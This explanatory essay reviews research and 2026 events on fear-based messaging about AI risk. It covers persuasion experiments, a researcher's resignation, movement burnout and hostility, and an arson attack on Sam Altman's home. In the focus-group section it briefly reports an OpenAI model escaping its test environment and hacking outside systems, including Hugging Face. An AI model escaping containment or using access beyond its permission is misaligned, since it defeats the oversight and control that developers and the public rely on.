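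Results varied widely between the samples, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The appeals worked better when they told people that they could do what the message recommended or that doing it would help. They also worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, which is mildly encouraging for someone collecting signatures. But only 71 of the samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. A frightening message also usually contains more alarming information than a mild one, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect came from the emotion and how much from the facts.

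In a follow-up, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) estimated the average effect of fear appeals on intentions and behaviour at 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a claim that the recommended action would work, and 0.18 when it included no claim about whether the action would work. Health campaigners can truthfully promise that the vaccine prevents tetanus, but anyone who strengthened a message about AI by promising that a letter to a senator will prevent human extinction would be deceiving people. The average effect was only 0.06 for environmental and social topics, which are probably closer to AI than smoking is.

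People's intentions are also easier to change than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes just one study that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were as likely to get vaccinated as those who saw one without it. Researchers still disagree about fear appeals in general, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who think the method makes people defensive and works only in rare cases.

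As of 2026, there appears to be no published randomized trial comparing an emotional case for AI risk with a technical one. The closest is an Oxford master's dissertation by a student who posted the results as Johanna. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none of them. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

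Those readers also found the frightening article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them, although the hopeful one had the highest average. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause the most. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

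Other recent experiments address related questions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a group that was given a packet of "Doomsday" articles, but only to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found that talk of extinction did not make people care less about present harms such as biased systems. Campaigners who talk about extinction can therefore worry less about drawing attention away from other people's causes.

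It is less clear whether they should expect to win anyone over. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. This result can be reconciled with the PauseAI contributor's view, because a message about jobs can be popular without bringing anyone into a campaign against extinction, and nobody in the survey had the chance to join one. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked may have persuaded some people.

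Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with the theory that reminders of death make people defensive. That explanation is doubtful because the 2015 meta-analysis tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and confirmed none of them.

Their advice is more troubling than their data. They recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They note that the story of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, makes such deaths seem more common than they may be, and they recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". This fits LessWrong's older definition of the Dark Arts. The stories are true and the cause may be good, but the method works by misleading people about how common such deaths are, and a larger effect in a survey would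 not make that more honest.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to messages on AI risk. The research firm Engagious ran the tests that summer, and participants used dials to register their reactions. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script instead described a recent event in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded to them like fearmongering.

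Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not assign people to scripts at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The result still suggests that a frightening message need not be a symmetric method, because an opponent with an equally good scriptwriter couldn't truthfully describe an escape that never happened.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest test of public alarm came a few weeks later. On September 8, 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the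 end of the decade.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob*. He also published a plan to continue building AI.

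There is good reason to think Coxon was sincere. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), he left two months before his stock options would have vested. His wording was looser than it might have been, because "could" covers anything from 1% to 90%, and Hubinger's decade ends several years after Coxon's. But his main factual claim was about what people in the industry believe, and one of the people best placed to know confirmed much of it the next day.

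Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the alarm that followed absurd and irresponsible. He accepts that anxiety about AI is rational, but thinks that AI leaders amplify every piece of evidence for their fears "in ominous terms and without qualification", and that people too busy to follow the subject are understandably terrified. Some of his essay is abuse, such as calling these leaders "jittery and off-putting". He argues better when he points out that launching nuclear weapons takes several humans, that banks keep backups cut off from any network, and that Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought in 2019 that GPT-2, very weak by today's standards, was too dangerous to release.

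The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to discount warnings from AI companies. If executives issue warnings whether or not a model is dangerous, the public learns very little from them. The episode is a weaker reason to discount Coxon's warning, because he gave up money to make it.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, doubts that sincerity matters much. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argues that a technology that could end civilisation sounds as if it can certainly handle office email. He thinks an honest warning can still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". He offers no evidence that Coxon's posts made anyone keener to buy AI products or shares.

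Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". Each line of attack spiked right after the resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups funded by the AI industry. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as hype, and he grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

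Johnston makes a good case that people with money at stake were among the loudest critics, but a weaker case that they created the backlash. He searched for accounts that were pushing these attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all critics had industry ties. A spike in criticism would also be expected after 170 million views, even without coordination. A critic with a financial interest can still be right that banks keep offline backups.

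## How fear and hostility affect judgment and conduct in the AI safety movement

An honest, persuasive warning can still harm the people who give it. Critics within the AI safety movement say that years of frightening talk have left many of its members hopeless, biased or hostile. Since April 2026 they have also had to consider whether such talk can lead to violence. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

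### Despair after "Death with Dignity"

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and suggested that people help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers weren't sure how seriously to take this. A comment that Yudkowsky endorsed explained that the title was a joke, and so was an answer near the end hinting that the whole post was a joke.

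Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second saves humanity in far more possible futures. He chose this scale largely for morale, because it lets people who expect to fail see that they are still achieving something.

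In the post, Yudkowsky also advised against much of what critics of fear worry about. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because the public would come to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. He also told them not to lie to keep others calm, or pretend that a hopeless plan might work just because the alternative was too sad.

Some readers still found it harmful. One was dismayed by its popularity and couldn't see how it would make anyone happier or more effective. Another said it had brought them to tears, and guessed that thoughts of doom badly hurt 10 to 40% of the researchers who face them every day. A reply post on LessWrong, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing", while acknowledging that other minds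 might work differently.

One commenter concluded from Yudkowsky's post that the experts had no plan, and set aside four days to find out whether they could make any progress on alignment themselves. Another made a similar decision and was rather excited about the chance to help save the world. These comments show that the same bleak message can motivate one person and demoralize another. They can't show which reaction is more common, since a reader who gave up would have had little reason to say so.

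A climate activist in the discussion gave a more practical reply. Members of the activist's group had become too depressed to act, and the group began to treat this as a threat to the whole campaign. It ran training on burnout and asked members which activities drained them and which gave them energy. The activist said this worked without anyone having to become more optimistic. If that is right, AI safety groups can look after their members without softening their forecasts.

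Hopelessness may also weaken people's ethics. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post wanted to revive strategies that people had rejected as too risky, and was willing to break ordinary moral rules for a tiny improvement in the odds of survival. They also suggested giving pairs of researchers methamphetamine and LSD, and letting one control an electrode in the other's pleasure centres. Another commenter said a third world war could be a great thing because the two sides would bomb each other's chip factories. Others objected that people would be doing something terrible and everyone would probably die anyway. These were idle comments on a forum, and the people who wrote them may have thought this way before they despaired.

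### Valentine on fear and burnout

Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, and left in 2018. He says he later realised that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In his post "Here's the exit", he told LessWrong readers that many of them were doing the same. On his account, some old emotional pain makes a person feel endangered, and intense thought about AI numbs the pain without treating it, so they keep going back to it. He urged these readers to "get sober", and saw basically no point in their working on AI risk until they had dealt with this.

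A few readers recognised themselves, including one who thought this would have been very good advice for their younger self and who still believed AI might kill everyone. Others had reached the same conclusion about AI but said their inner lives were nothing like this. Both replies make it harder to explain the belief away as a symptom of panic, since people can evidently hold it with or without panicking.

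The researcher Richard Ngo agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions, but objected to the all-or-nothing framing. He thought most good work in history was done by people who were still partway through sorting out their emotions. Another reader complained that the argument would work against anything people care about, including the Boston Red Sox, and that it left no way to disagree without seeming to prove the diagnosis.

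Valentine was more careful in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). He wrote that for two decades the community's strategy had been to frighten people into giving money, doing research or frightening others. He argued that this makes sense in a burning house but not in one sinking into quicksand over decades, because people can't stay alarmed for that long. Without a quick way out, they end up exhausted and still in the same danger. He blamed the strategy for much of the bad behaviour he had seen, such as deceit about what projects were for and a habit of calling outsiders "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. He included himself among those at fault, but he described no particular cases, so it is hard to tell how much came from fear and how much from ordinary ambition.

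He also repeated a version of his theory about old pain, while admitting that it might be wrong and would be hard to disprove. He asked the community to agree in advance to stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025. The first person to reply pointed out that most people who expected powerful AI soon were thinking of roughly 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their forecasts. AI has advanced so much since then that his condition may never be met.

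Another reader defended concern and urgency, arguing that soldiers live with far more fear than AI safety researchers do, and that this is a reason to look after soldiers while still treating defence as urgent. The reader added that charities buying mosquito nets also make donors feel bad, and that a person who refused ever to feel bad would have to do without a conscience. But the reader thought organisations working on AI should avoid sensationalism, and remembered LessWrong members who treated AI researchers much as militant vegans treat people who eat meat.

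### Confirmation bias

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study the brain mechanisms behind cognitive bias, wrote more generally in 2026 about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. One of its causes is motivated reasoning, in which people steer towards a conclusion because they want it to be true or would find it uncomfortable to give up.

The bias can enter when people frame a question, choose which evidence to look at, judge how good it is, and later remember some of it better than the rest. Herd cites experiments in which people strongly preferred to read material that agreed with them (an odds ratio of 1.92), and others in which they typically rated evidence 8 to 16% higher when it suited them. The effects on memory were about 10% or less, and sometimes went the other way. Herd multiplies the effects together because each stage supplies the material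 for the next.

Take a scientist who tries to look at all the evidence but is attached to a favourite way of framing the problem. Herd's estimates for framing, selection, evaluation and memory are:

1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 1.69

Herd then assumes that the people this scientist trusts add a second set of biases of the same size, which brings the total to about 2.9. Herd lowers this to 2.3 because the biases won't all push in the same direction. If a fair reading of the evidence gave a claim even odds, the scientist would put it at 2.3 to 1, or about 70%. A typical participant in the experiments, by the same method, would put it at about 87%.

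These figures are very rough, as Herd says repeatedly. The framing figure and most of the second set are guesses. Someone who rates an argument 12% higher also hasn't necessarily changed their odds by 12%. The idea that small biases can add up is more plausible than any particular total.

Herd expects the problem to be serious for AI because there is so little direct evidence to correct mistaken beliefs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that experts can trust their intuition when their field, like chess or firefighting, offers stable patterns, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. People who predict what superintelligence will do have almost none of these.

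None of the experiments Herd describes tested fear of AI, and the one most relevant to fear gives Valentine little support. It used a puzzle in which people test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Most choose cards that could confirm the rule and ignore the one that could refute it. In 2002, Dawson and colleagues told some participants that refuting the rule would count against evidence that they might die early, or against an unflattering stereotype. About 50% of these participants tried to refute it, compared with about 15% of the others. People apparently tested a conclusion harder when it frightened them. If the same is true of AI, frightened people would have a motive to look for reasons why they aren't going to die.

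Herd thinks the bias could lower or raise people's estimates of the risk. People may want to look forward to a bright future, or they may be proud of being able to face doom. This is a good reason for both sides to be less confident, but it doesn't show whether someone who is afraid of AI overestimates or underestimates the risk. Herd's recommendations include being polite, because people who are irritated with a speaker will resist the speaker's argument.

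### Naming enemies

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a more dangerous effect of impoliteness. Its writer believes that some campaigners are increasing the risk of extinction by encouraging powerful people to see each other as enemies. However, the writer tries to defend only a simpler claim, that enmity leads to conflict and conflict leads to catastrophe.

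The writer distinguishes enmity from conflict. Two parties in conflict may still look for an arrangement that suits both. But if Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of whatever she wants, she has no reason to look for one, because she believes none can exist. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are therefore more likely to try, and advanced AI would give them better means of doing so.

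The post ranks ways of talking about two rival leaders from harmless to serious. In the harmless case, Alice is asked in private whether they hate each other and says she isn't sure. Telling an unconnected colleague that they do is slightly worse, and telling several colleagues with ties to both sides is worse again. Announcing it in a meeting that both groups attend is more serious still. The most serious example is a prominent social media post telling one leader that the other hates him and wants to destroy him. Alice may be sincere in every case, and even right, but the writer objects to how often, how loudly and to whom she says it.

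The main public example is a post by Yudkowsky telling Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The writer who cites the post doubted that they would, and was surprised that hardly anyone had asked whether saying this to a military leader was helpful. The writer guessed that hundreds of people in AI safety do something similar, but had seen most of it in private conversations, which makes the pattern hard for others to check. The later steps from enmity to catastrophe are a hypothesis.

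One reader replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that if the heads of AI companies already regard governments as obstacles, a government that doesn't realise this is worse off and should be told. This reader took Yudkowsky to be warning political leaders in general. The writer agreed that warnings can help people, but thought this one mostly provoked both sides, since Yudkowsky had also been attacking Hegseth.

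Another commenter defended frankness by citing Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose relationship the commenter thought had gone well beyond ordinary competition. Officials attend AI summits and researchers write plans on the assumption that such people can cooperate, and the commenter argued that those plans will be based on a mistake if everyone who knows better stays tactfully silent. The commenter also thought that people who adjust the truth even slightly for the sake of good relations will lose the trust of an audience that cares about truth above all.

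This is a strong defence of saying that Altman and Amodei distrust each other, but a weaker one of the toilet paper, because Hegseth would have learned just as much from a plainer sentence about the companies' intentions.

The dispute sharpened when one member wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies". Another answered that researchers who are told they are evil may start to see themselves that way, and that colleagues who could have talked them out of the work may stop trying. The first member still disagreed, arguing that others would line up for the money whenever a researcher quit, and wanted the researchers stopped whether or not they could be persuaded.

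Another commenter pointed out that many people who fear vaccines also sincerely believe that scientists are endangering their families. The first member called the comparison dishonest, since accomplished scientists do say that AI could kill everyone. That is a good reply about the evidence, but the commenter was also worried about the effects of hatred when the person who feels it turns out to be wrong.

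### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers allegedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written online about existential risk from AI. The allegations against him remain unproven. Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

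Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public Discord server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", which refers to a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

If the allegations are true, fear of AI is a plausible motive. His 34 messages on a public server are evidence that he took part in discussion there, but not that anything he read there led him to attack anyone. He may have joined because he was already frightened. Many other people have read the same warnings without hurting anybody. Nobody knows what he would have done if the warnings had been gentler.

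A campaigner can still be careless in talking about violence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He could have said that originally without hiding anything about the risk.

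Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a small, technical community warning about extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. On this view, frightened people are more likely to consider violence when they have no realistic way to influence AI companies, and the remedy is to organise more people around jobs, children and surveillance as well as extinction. Transformer adds that climate activists have warned the public of an existential threat for decades without a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives.

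The climate comparison is some evidence that a frightening message does not have to lead to violence, although few climate campaigners say that a handful of named companies may kill everyone within years. The case for a broader movement is harder to judge. By Transformer's own account, people close to AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram celebrated it. A broader movement would recruit some of these outsiders, which might give them something better to do with their anger but would also bring more of it into the movement.

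### Alexander and Pinker

Hostility can affect an argument even when nobody is in danger. On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. He complained that Pinker had said, or had promoted others who said, that people feared AI because they were male, that their unconventional lives made them untrustworthy, and that they were paranoid and should be laughed out of the room.

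In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate before an audience. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward clever put-downs and bring out people's instincts about dominance. He added that the result depends on who turns up to vote. He had taken part in only one, which he won after Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker apologised to Alexander for any offence and called his integrity inspiring, but denied ever criticising him personally. He still thought most stories of AI doom were preposterous, and said Alexander was taking an attack on an idea as an attack on himself.

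Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because California law doesn't allow him to challenge people to duels. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and admitted it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. In 2017 he had written that a productive debate needs mutual respect and no audience, so he was proposing almost exactly what he had warned against. Yudkowsky's remark that arguments become soldiers seems to fit, except that Alexander was open about what he was doing.

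Pinker thinks intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes all-powerful, since any mind is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world by observation. Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense of "more intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He said Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better. Models in 2022 could fail to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it easily, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander concluded that Pinker was "just being stubborn".

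In November Pinker published a much longer reply. He opened it with the scene in "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismissed such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins also points out that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

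The letters did not make the two men friendlier, but they had an advantage over the debate Alexander first wanted. Readers who think he was unfair to Pinker can still check Pinker's 2022 predictions against what the models did next.
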